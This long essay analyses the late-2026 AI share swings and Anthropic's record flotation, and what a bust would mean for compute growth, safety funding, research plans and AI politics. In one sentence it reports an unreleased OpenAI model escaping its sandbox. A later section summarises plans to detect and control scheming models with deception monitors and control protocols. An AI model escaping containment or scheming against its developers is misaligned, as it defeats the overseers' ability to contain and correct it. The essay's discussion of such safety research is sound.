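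Anthropic went ahead with its listing in the middle of this, selling 980 million shares for $81 billion in the largest flotation on record and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Investors wanted several times as many shares as were on offer, even though the shares gave them very little control. A company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

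Anthropic's shares soon swung as wildly as the rest. They were down about 9% on their second day, 20 November, when Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The next week they fell below the offer price, to as low as $74 according to CNA. On 1 December they closed at $110.76, a third above the offer price. The company's business could hardly have changed enough in a week or so to justify a rise of about 50% from that low.

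By then other AI shares were recovering as well. The S&P 500 had fallen more than 11% below its October record, but on 1 December it was within 5.3% of that high, according to HeadTopics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*. Nvidia was still about 34% below its record. The S&P 500 was up about 8% for the year and the Nasdaq almost 7%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). The next day Nvidia's shares fell again and dragged on the Nasdaq, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed; Nvidia weighs on Nasdaq* (2026).

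### Correction or burst?

One argument that this was only a correction is that most past falls did not coincide with a recession. The economist Jared Bernstein counts 45 falls of 10% or more in the S&P 500 since 1929, including the current one. Of the 44 earlier falls, 29 did not coincide with a recession and 15 did. Valuations don't look extreme either. At the start of December the S&P 500 was trading at about 17 times its companies' expected earnings, the lowest multiple since 2023. BlackRock's research arm treated the sell-off as a chance to buy and raised its rating on American shares. Ives thinks the market had been pricing in a world where the AI revolution "doesn't happen", and that the build-out is less than 15% complete.

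That low valuation is reassuring only if the expected earnings materialize, and many of those earnings depend on continued AI spending. Ives has been a technology bull for years, so his optimism is weak evidence. The rebound is weak evidence too. Bernstein points out that the market rallied several times during the dot-com crash and was almost back at its peak after 125 trading days, then fell for more than two years. After the 1987 crash, the market looked much worse at the same stage than it does now, but it recovered fairly quickly.

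Bernstein discusses a narrower theory from James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal, who thinks there was a "mini-bubble" in data centres and chips that may have already burst. Micron's shares nearly quadrupled in three months and then lost more than half their value. Chip shares as a group doubled and then fell 43%. CoreWeave's shares more than quadrupled after its flotation in 2025 and have since lost the whole gain. The giants that earn most of their income outside AI held up much better, but Bernstein thinks there is a good chance that the damage will spread to them. In the worst case that Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard sketched in October, American shares would fall at least 30% and lenders would lose up to $200 billion.

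In a post of 30 November, Cahn tries to explain how share prices could fall while the technology improved. He argues that AI has never been stronger and that "the vibes have never been worse", because investors had treated AI and capex as the same thing. He writes that models can now do useful work in chip design, circuit boards and battery research, and that people spend hours a day playing AI-generated games. But he says spending on data centres had become unsustainable, and too much of it was circular. He thinks the fall in share prices is probably just beginning.

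He also expects it to hit AI start-ups harder than the 2022 downturn hit software companies. In 2022 a software company could lay off staff and live on its subscription revenue. An AI start-up has few staff to lay off and spends almost all its money on computing, so when investors stop funding it, it has to accept a much lower valuation or go bankrupt. He adds that many venture funds have already spent their 2026 budgets.

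Cahn's evidence about the technology is the weakest part of the post. Much of it comes from start-ups and from demonstrations he has seen, and as an AI investor he has an obvious reason to find them impressive. He admits he may be too early again. But his distinction between AI and capex is good, and the figures mostly fit it.

The claim that AI doesn't work has held up worst. More than 1,900 customers have each spent at least $1 million with Anthropic in the past year, and its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as they had a year before. Some of that spending may be wasteful, since studies find that much of the extra code written with AI never becomes released software, and companies have begun to notice. The chief executive of the software company Vercel said that businesses were moving past using as much AI as possible and mixing in smaller, cheaper models, according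 to Newcomer's *13 Videos from CVAI*. That will hold down bills, but customers who found AI useless would stop buying it rather than mix in cheaper models.

The claim that the profits will go to others has more support. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times its level a year earlier, but the company was cutting prices and its operating profit turned into a loss, as one would expect if competition were passing the gains on to customers. Most of that loss came from short-term computing costs and charges for an employee donation programme, however, so it may not last. A few quarters of results should show whether margins recover as cheaper long-term capacity comes into use.

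Investors clearly paid too much for chip suppliers and heavily indebted data-centre companies in the summer of 2026. The hardest question is whether companies have spent too much. For the four giants, the answer depends on future revenue. Fitzgerald expects their capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, so the amount they need to earn back is still rising.

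## What would a bust mean for AI risk?

If AI funding fell far below its present rate, the companies building the strongest models would have less money for chips, staff and lobbying. Some people who worry about AI see this as the best chance of making it safer, while others think it would make things worse.

The forum discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped* separates two ways a bust could matter. It could slow progress, because nobody would pay to train new models, and it could be evidence that AGI was further off than investors had thought. The strength of that evidence depends on why investors pulled out. If customers stopped paying because the models couldn't do the work, forecasters should move their AGI dates later. But NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) blames the November falls on interest rates, the elections and Nvidia's scandal, which reveal little about what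 models can do. The falls therefore matter more for their effect on funding than as evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Slower growth in compute

The simplest reason to expect less risk after a bust is that training compute would grow more slowly, so dangerous abilities would arrive later. The delay can be estimated by assuming that each doubling of the time horizon takes the same multiple of training compute.

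If compute grows fivefold a year and horizons double every four months, each doubling takes 5^(1/3), or about 1.71, times as much compute as the last. If compute only doubles each year, growing by that factor takes log₂(1.71) ≈ 0.77 years, so horizons double every nine months or slightly longer.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect something like this. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Growth in efficiency therefore settles at a fixed multiple of growth in experimental compute, and when compute slows, both slow together:

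future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

They checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families. They estimate that ten times the compute with unchanged algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

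Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and the slowdown delays the same horizon at 80% success by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. These dates are based on the seven-month doubling time measured from 2019 to 2025, so they already look too late, but the model's proportional rule can be applied to a faster trend.

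The table applies different assumptions to the same fall in compute growth, from fivefold to twofold a year. The last column shows how long it would take to get from a 12-hour horizon to a one-month horizon.

| Assumption | Doubling time | 12 hours to one month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No slowdown | 4 months | 15 months |
| Algorithms still improve threefold a year | 6 months | 23 months |
| Algorithms depend on staff too, and staff still grows 1.6-fold a year | 8 months | 30 months |
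| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 9.3 months | 35 months |

The true effect could be larger than any of these. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for a slight levelling off in the horizons of the biggest Llama and Qwen models, their estimated delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. A company short of compute might also cut training before it cut service to paying customers. A commenter on a post by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argues that a bust would also slow the flow of people into the field.

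The effect could also be smaller. The model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress, which rules out AI speeding up its own research without more chips. If Claude is already responsible for much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, a shortage of chips would slow progress less than the table suggests.

The proportional rule also fits the recent past badly. Horizons went from doubling every seven months to doubling about every four. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, the rule implies that its growth sped up to about elevenfold a year, yet OpenAI's spending on research compute did not even double in 2025. Reasoning training probably accounts for much of the difference, and another new method could speed up progress in the same way during a bust.

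All of this assumes that a bust would soon cut compute growth. The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts this in *Bubble Politics*, written after GPT-5's release, because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of building. In late October 2026, when AI shares were already falling, Anthropic took on a new $63 billion debt deal for Google's AI chips, according to Zvi's *AI #192*. Weaker builders are worse off. CNA reported that the yield on some of CoreWeave's bonds was almost 18% by late November. Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* describes how this could spread: costlier finance delays data centres, chipmakers get fewer orders, and lower revenue limits investment again.

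### What the extra time would buy

A delay lowers risk only if somebody uses the extra time. Safety researchers probably would, because they are always studying models that are about to be replaced. If time horizons double every four months, the newest models' horizons grow eightfold during a year-long study. If they double every nine months, they grow to about two and a half times their original length, and the findings are more likely to apply to the newest models.

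Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, a column by a Chicago finance professor who once ran India's central bank, argues that slower building would give regulation time to catch up, so that the founders of AI companies are not the only ones deciding how much risk the world should accept. Slower building would also make AI more expensive to use, giving employers a reason to hesitate before replacing staff.

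*The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don't grieve just yet*, an Indian Express article by a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes a similar case for a "good bust". The dean keeps a register of 103 AI risk incidents, including wrongful arrests and biased welfare algorithms. For about four in five, a law already existed that could compensate the victims or deter a repeat, and a pause would give officials time to enforce it. This is a good argument about harms that have already happened, but it is weaker for the risks that most worry safety researchers, such as losing control of a very capable system, because existing laws were not written for those risks.

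The two columns also treat a pause on building and a financial bust as nearly the same event. But a ban on new data centres would make computing scarce and expensive, while a bust caused by weak demand would leave excess capacity and make it cheaper. The slower replacement of workers hoped for in the Mint column depends on computing being scarce.

Not everyone concerned about AI risk wants the extra time. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress depends on investors' momentum, which would be hard to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter". Steadily improving chips would then be the only remaining source of progress. If computing per dollar doubled every two years and spending stayed flat, the proportional rule would give a doubling time of about 19 months. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate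 risk of extinction. Someone who doesn't share that view can accept the forecast and welcome an AI winter.

### Lobbying and the charge of hype

Companies short of money would have less to spend on political campaigns. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a forum question from 2024, suggested using such a lull to pass controls on large models, including approval before sale. Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, took up the idea and expected the bubble to burst by 2027. He thought it better to campaign while the industry was weak than after it had AI that could act on its own. The most popular reply, from Seth Herd, complained that the post never explained how to use a crash.

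Leicht objects that people who work on AI policy earned their credibility by being right that AI would move faster than expected, and that after a burst, policymakers would look back at their old memos and hold the mistaken forecasts against them. Proposals about catastrophic risk would suffer most, because they depend on policymakers believing in very fast progress. He writes that safety policy already lacks a natural political home, since the right dislikes the regulation and the left doubts the technology. He expects anti-AI populists to gain, as they could dismiss careful warnings along with the sales talk. A severe crash would also give lawmakers other problems to deal with. The Economist, quoted in The Indian Express, estimates that a fall the size of the dot-com crash would wipe out 8% of American household wealth.

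He advises advocates to say little until the conversation picks up again. That would miss the opportunity Remmelt wants to use. The advice suits people whose earlier claims were mainly about investment and dates. Advocates who had warned about specific failures, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, have less to retract.

Remmelt and Leicht had imagined falling shares affecting politics, but in late 2026 politics helped to bring shares down, according to CNA, which attributed part of the rout to Democratic election victories that promised more regulation. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026), published in Newsweek, argued that the crash was better understood as a judgment on how companies finance AI than as proof that AI was hype. I think Leicht's fear is more likely to come true after a long slump in which products also stop improving noticeably,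 and neither has happened yet.

### Survivors, rescuers and spare chips

A bust would probably leave fewer companies. The investment strategist Hank Smith told NHPR that firms like Meta and Apple are unlikely to go out of business the way many dot-coms did, and they could buy weaker rivals. Regulators could inspect four laboratories more easily than ten, and four could more easily agree to slow down. But a buyer could drop the previous owners' safety commitments, and a few firms would hold more of the power that AI brings. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) forecasts gains for China as American firms weaken and funders turn to cheaper open-source models. That would give American companies a stronger excuse to race.

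If a leading laboratory could not find a buyer, the government might take a stake in it. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the struggling chipmaker Intel, paid for partly with money meant for secure military chips. A state that owned part of an AI company could demand inspections, but it would also have a financial reason to regulate the company lightly and a military reason to want stronger models. This is speculative, since OpenAI and Anthropic can still raise billions privately.

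Leftover chips would weaken the case that a bust slows progress. If a laboratory's training budget and the price of computing both halved, it could still train on as much compute as before. Cheaper computing would also let more developers afford large training runs, including some who do little safety testing. The Indian Express column predicts benefits, such as the use of idle data centres for drug discovery and climate models, and says struggling companies will release more open models. A model with published weights can't be recalled if it turns out to be dangerous. Progress could also become less even, because if algorithms kept improving while chips sat idle, abilities might jump when the money came back. None of this had started by the third quarter of 2026, when computing was still scarce and expensive.

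### Earlier busts

AI has been through two "winters", from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. According to the Indian Express column, they pushed researchers towards machine learning, which led to the present boom. Funders lost patience with promises then, as they might in a bust now. But the systems of the time did little that customers would pay for, whereas Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly, so a winter on that scale would require customers to leave as well as investors. This history is also mixed news for safety, because machine learning produces systems that people struggle to understand.

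The dot-com crash is closer financially, because investors had again paid for more capacity than customers needed. Its cheap leftover fibre later helped the internet to grow. Leftover chips would be less useful because they wear out or become obsolete much faster than cables, although buildings and power connections last longer. More importantly, as the commenter on Todd's post points out, much of AI's progress comes from exponential growth in investment, so a bust might slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. This seems right for training compute, but the table above suggests that a lot depends on where better algorithms come from.

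Railways and electricity also led to investment bubbles, as Jared Bernstein notes. The Indian Express column claims that a slowdown gave electricity regulators time to form. That is encouraging, but electricity's dangers were visible and local, so regulators could learn from accidents. Safety researchers fear that some AI accidents would be too large to learn from.

### Training plans and safety staff in late 2026

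Safety teams bring in no revenue, so a company short of cash might cut them first. The two best-known disputes of 2026 don't show this happening. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July, before the rout, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say they had been pushing for more cooperation on safety. They had also warned about new model designs that could speed up progress but make AI harder to monitor. A company looking for cheaper ways to improve its models would be tempted by such designs, so a bust could make AI harder to monitor even if no company cut safety staff to save money.

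Outside scrutiny has increased in the meantime. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but not to its model designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, but METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share.

There don't seem to be any reports of a laboratory cutting a training run because of the falls. OpenAI did slow its training in August, but Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, attributes this to an unreleased model escaping its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Laboratories kept releasing new models during the falls. Zvi, in *AI #195*, lists Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of GPT-6.2 and two Google models by 19 November.

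The next harm to watch for is pressure to release models early, because OpenAI needs revenue more than it did in August. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's growth had stalled since the third quarter, partly because GPT-6.2 sold slowly. The report put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's target. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, so the two figures probably count different things. OpenAI is now trying to raise $20 billion, down from at least $30 billion. It slowed its training in August, when it could raise money easily, and hasn't yet had to make the same choice when investors are wary.

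## How did the swings change AI safety's plans and funding?

The hope that a bust would give safety work more time had also come up in November 2024, when the stories about a scaling wall appeared. Platformer wrote then that a roadblock would leave more time to align AI systems with human values, and give schools, publishers and politicians longer to adjust to existing AI. But it warned that this could be "a kind of wishful thinking", because test-time compute had given the companies another way to make progress.

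There was little time to plan around a slowdown, because OpenAI announced o3 about six weeks after the first story about one. Within weeks of the announcement, people were writing plans for AGI by 2027.

### Plans for AGI by 2027

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). He imagined an AI company telling him that it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow his safety plan, as long as the plan didn't delay it by more than three months. He didn't think anyone had a good enough plan to give the company.

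Hobbhahn's median forecast had AI replacing a top researcher at an AI company in 2027 and companies running between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. He chose these dates partly because of o3. He had previously thought there was a roughly 30% chance that using test-time compute well would be a major obstacle, but he wrote that o1 and o3 had convinced him it probably wouldn't be. He argued that people with later medians still needed a plan because they should give his dates at least a 10% chance.

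He set two minimum goals. First, a company has to protect its model's weights well enough to stop most attacks by the best state hackers, because other safeguards do little good if someone steals the model. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up research, perhaps tenfold, must not be able to succeed at scheming, or secretly working against its developers. A company that met both goals could use that AI to do a century's worth of safety research in under a year, before building anything stronger.

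Hobbhahn assumed that there would be no scientific breakthroughs or major new laws, and that no company would stop racing. His priorities were therefore things that researchers could start at once with better versions of existing tools:

- Keep models' written-out reasoning readable, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and makes high-stakes ones five times as expensive.
- Run small, cheap programs that check a model's reasoning and actions for signs of deception.
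- Develop "control", which Redwood Research defines as keeping a model useful and safe on the assumption that it is scheming.
- Find out when and why models scheme, for example by searching 100 million real responses.

Progress has been slightly slower than he forecast. He expected AI to do eight-hour machine-learning tasks reliably in 2026, but the last 80% time horizon on METR's chart is about four hours, half that length. The assumption that nobody would stop racing may have been too pessimistic, since OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 and several company leaders called for a slower pace in September.

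*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a post from the same period, drew on workshops with about 50 people and assumed a median AGI date of 2027. Its author already expected AGI soon and hadn't changed their mind much because of o3, but wrote for readers whose expectations o3 had changed. Like *AI 2027*, the post overestimated progress on SWE-bench, predicting a score of about 85% by the end of June 2025.

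The largest change of direction came from 80,000 Hours. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but had also advised on many other causes. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it announced that it would publish almost nothing new on topics unrelated to AGI. It also planned to be more selective about listing jobs outside that focus and to spend less effort building the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. It kept its old articles online and went ahead with a general career guide.

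The forum copy of 80000_Hours and Bowerman's *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) is dated 20 March, three months after o3. The timing suggests that the change in mood mattered, but o3 was at most part of the reason, because 80,000 Hours described a longer shift in its views. It wrote that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also saw a window for influencing AGI before laws and norms were in place.

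80,000 Hours called the change a bet that might fail. It promised to identify signs that the plan was going wrong, but didn't name any in the announcement. Without them, neither the organisation nor its critics could easily tell whether a disappointment like GPT-5 should change the plan.

Short-timeline plans leave little room for theoretical research that takes ten years to produce results. Some defenders of this research argue that even unfinished theory could guide the AI systems that later take over the work. The argument is convenient for people already doing theory, but it fits Hobbhahn's plan, since his automated safety researchers would need ideas to start from.

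### After GPT-5

GPT-5 changed forecasts more than plans. Redwood Research lowered its odds of early automation in August 2025, and the AI Futures Project published later dates around the new year. No large safety organisation seems to have announced a longer-term plan in response. An organisation with staff and projects under way can't change direction as quickly as a forecaster can revise a number. 80,000 Hours had said it would have "a reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach.

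Urgency returned in 2026. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presented the best course of action that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project could think of. Plan A starts from a timeline similar to that of *AI 2027*, but Astral Codex Ten described it as a wish list, not another prediction. Plan A describes what could happen if people were willing to change course, whereas Hobbhahn had asked what to do if nobody would slow down.

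### Should people work on early AGI or late AGI?

Someone choosing what to work on has to weigh how likely AGI is to come soon against how much good the work would do in that case. Suppose one project helps only if AGI comes within five years and another helps only if it comes later. The project aimed at early AGI is the better choice if

p × S > (1 − p) × L

Here p is the chance that AGI comes within five years, S is the good the early project does if AGI comes by then, and L is the good the later project does if it doesn't. Rearranging the formula shows that S/L has to be greater than (1 − p)/p. If p is 20%, this is 0.8/0.2, so the early project has to do more than four times as much good as the later one.

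One person's work on AI safety might matter more if AGI comes soon, because hardly anyone except the people already working on safety will be able to help. If it comes in 2040, thousands of others will have joined them.

Work aimed at early AGI is also rarely useless if AGI comes late, because the field keeps the tools and the trained people. The table shows how much better the early project has to be under two assumptions about what happens if AGI comes late. In the first, the early project does no good, and in the second, it does half as much good as the later project would.

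| Chance that AGI comes soon | Advantage needed, nothing carries over | Advantage needed, half carries over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 times | 4.5 times |
| 20% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 35% | 1.9 times | 0.9 times |
| 50% | 1 time | 0.5 times |
| 65% | 0.5 times | 0.3 times |

The 35% and 65% rows match the ends of the AI Futures Project's November 2026 range for the probability that all white-collar work is automated before 2028. Someone who moved from 20% to 65% would go from choosing the early project only if it did four times as much good as the alternative to choosing it even if it did about half as much. Swings in forecasts can therefore reverse a career decision. Few people can change careers every six months, so it makes sense not to act on each new forecast immediately.

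The same arithmetic applies to gambles, such as a dramatic public campaign that would help only if AGI is near and would otherwise damage the credibility of people who work on safety. If the chance that AGI is near is 20%, the benefit has to be more than four times the damage for the campaign to be worthwhile. Slow projects can still be worthwhile too. A doctorate that takes five years to become useful keeps 80% of its expected value if the chance of AGI in that time is 20%.

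### Forethought's argument

Many people in AI safety think early AGI deserves extra attention because fewer people are preparing for it and the danger is greater. Forethought's January 2026 research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, accepts that these points are important but argues that they leave out too much. "Leverage" here means how much good an effort does if AGI comes at a particular time, regardless of how likely that timing is. The note compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045.

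The value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. People usually compare only the reduction in risk. Two Forethought researchers, identified as Mia and Will, also estimated how good the future would be. They each multiplied four probabilities, all conditional on no AI takeover and on the earlier conditions in the table. Mia's figures come first.

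| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and can make deals with one another | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
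| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

The note gives 0.14 and 0.043 for 2045, but multiplying the four probabilities gives the figures above. Either way, 2035 is the best of the three dates. Will's products are much lower than Mia's because he thinks good enough values are much less likely, but their comparisons between dates are similar. By Mia's estimates, the future is worth 29% more if AGI comes in 2035 than in 2027, and by Will's, 54% more.

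Someone trying to prevent a takeover therefore needs to reduce the risk by 29% to 54% more in the 2027 case than in the 2035 case to do as much good, before allowing for how likely each date is. If she gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2035 an 80% chance, those odds alone mean she needs to reduce the risk four times as much in the 2027 case. Combining both factors raises that to between 5.2 and 6.2 times.

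The estimates depend on debatable judgements. AGI in 2027 does worse mainly because a sudden change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. AGI in 2045 does worse mainly because China is more likely to be ahead by then, and both researchers put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China dominates. Anyone who disagrees about China could rank the dates differently. Forethought says that, with a slightly different model or on a different day, its researchers might easily have put 2027 first. They thought the numbers mattered less than the idea that people should ask how good a future they are saving.

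Forethought says experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on early AGI, because they can reduce the risk most in that case. It advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. It suggests that people trying to improve the future, beyond preventing a takeover, tentatively plan for about 2045, since their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which is more likely with more time. It also says that outreach to school pupils, support for junior politicians and building up AI safety in China make more sense if AGI is late.

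People who prefer to focus on early AGI reply that this work would help more if AGI came late than work for late AGI would help if it came early. They add that the near future is easier to plan for, because its companies, models and officials are mostly the ones we know now. Both are good arguments for researchers choosing their next project, but weaker ones for someone deciding whether to found a training programme, since Forethought is right that some work for the 2030s has to start now.

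### Spend now or save?

Funders face the same choice with money. A foundation with $100 million that earns 7% a year will have about $140 million in five years. If there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives first and makes the money useless, the expected amount is $112 million, and saving is worthwhile only if a later dollar does at least 89% as much good as one spent today. If the chance is 40%, the expected amount is $84 million, and a later dollar has to do at least 19% more good than one spent today.

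Funders disagree about how much good later donations will do. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued that if wealthy Anthropic staff were about to give large sums to the same charities as other donors, the other donors' money would do more good if it arrived first. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) reports that he planned his own donations on that basis. Forethought argues that later donations could do more good, because there will be more good organisations to fund if AGI takes longer, and money might eventually pay for large numbers of AI systems to do safety research.

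Holding AI shares complicates the decision. The shares are likely to be worth most if AGI comes soon, but that is also when money is hardest to spend well, because new organisations take years to build. Forethought expects the safety community to be fairly rich if AGI arrives in 2027 but unable to use most of its money effectively. If AGI is late and the boom ends in a crash, the community will have less money but enough time to spend it.

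Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder with a long record in AI safety. It has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, mostly on behalf of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, a November 2026 Associated Press story published by KSL, quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as saying in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because "we want to spend faster in response to these trends". In the story, the remark follows news that Coefficient had raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion because it expected much more funding for such work.

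This is evidence that Coefficient is spending faster because it expects others to give more, as Kaufman advised. Shorter AGI timelines may also have caused the change, since a funder that expects AGI soon has a reason to hurry, but the story doesn't establish this or quote Berger saying so.

### Billions in Anthropic shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when the company was valued at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the pledge was worth about $37.8 billion. By the time Anthropic went public, the pledge was worth $112 billion, about 14 times what Coefficient has given since 2014. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth roughly $75 billion at the offer price, into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own.

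Nobody has said how much of this will go to AI safety. Many charities in other fields are preparing for it. Before the flotation, Woo reported in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that philanthropies were already talking to potential donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of mobile phones to reach more people. If a tenth of the founders' pledge went to safety, that would be about $11 billion, more than Coefficient has given to all its causes combined.

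The pledge's value also rises and falls with the share price. The table shows the $112 billion scaled to the prices Anthropic's shares reached in their first two weeks of trading.

| Moment | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer price | $83 | $112 billion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | About $150 billion |
| Low in the following week | $74 | About $100 billion |
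| Close on 1 December | $110.76 | About $149 billion |

*Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading*, by Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha, gives roughly similar figures. It puts the founders' combined wealth at $166 billion on the first day, when the shares closed at $97.17. Eighty per cent of that is $133 billion. Between the first trade and the low, the value of the pledge fell by about $50 billion, around six times everything Coefficient has given.

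Charities lost very little actual money in those weeks, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. The share price then will matter much more to charities than the price in November. Some employees could sell part of their holdings from the first day, and more shares become available after the company reports its earnings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth over $280 million to the banks running the flotation, but the reports don't mention any of that money going to charity yet. No safety organisation seems to have announced cuts because of the fall.

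Current safety grants also depend less on Anthropic than the size of the pledge suggests. Moskovitz's money comes mostly from Facebook, and he and Tuna have moved their own stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit. If AI shares crashed, the field would mainly lose the growth it expects, and organisations that had already hired staff in anticipation of that growth would suffer most. Effective altruist charities had a similar experience in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. They lost grants promised by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and some had to return money. Kaufman argues that nobody would claw back gifts of Anthropic shares, because the staff earned them legitimately. Even so, charities could still lose pledged money that is tied up in shares.

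### Donors with a stake in the company

The donations could also affect who gets to criticise Anthropic. Its updated safety policy of February 2026 calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy update and is married to Daniela Amodei, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews. Transformer gives METR as an example.

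Donors who work in AI may also avoid groups that want to stop AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Elmore isn't a neutral source, because Coefficient turned her down, and Coefficient may simply think her methods don't work. Transformer isn't neutral either, because Coefficient is its main funder.

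The incentive exists even if every donor means well. An employee who plans to give away Anthropic shares has less to give if regulation or a pause lowers the share price. A reviewer whose main donors hold those shares could satisfy the rule about financial interests and still lose income by publishing a finding that lowers the price.

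## How did the swings change political urgency about AI?

Safety groups need money, but much of what they want, such as compulsory testing of new models, also requires politicians who believe the danger is near. American politicians' arguments about AI shifted with each swing in expectations, but White House policy shifted much less.

### GPT-5 as a reason not to regulate

By mid-2025 a few members of Congress were treating AGI as a near-term problem. At a House hearing described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that AI from either America or China "should not be released until we know it's safe".

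Then GPT-5 disappointed, and two days after its launch David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. In the full post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted, he wrote that the leading models scored about the same, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He said doomers had predicted a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. He welcomed the competition because he most feared a government and a dominant company joining forces to censor people. He granted that the race "could change".

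Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, went further, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Zvi, 2025, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*).

Sacks was right that no company had pulled away, but *AI 2027* placed its takeoff in 2027, so a close race in August 2025 was no evidence against it. His caveat also turned out to matter, because a year later Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up.

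Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* was the quickest reply. It pointed out that GPT-5 sat exactly on METR's trend and expressed concern that people like Sacks would now have a false sense of security. Zvi added that Krishnan's claim was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year. Laws take longer than that to write, so policy has to allow for later dates too.

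The claim seems to have changed little that the government did, though GPT-5 gave officials a new argument for a policy they already had. Zvi noted that before the launch, the administration was already measuring the AI race by market share, mostly Nvidia's, and had struck a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates. The campaign to stop states regulating AI had also begun by then. When Congress would not pass a ten-year ban on state rules, Trump tried to impose one by executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

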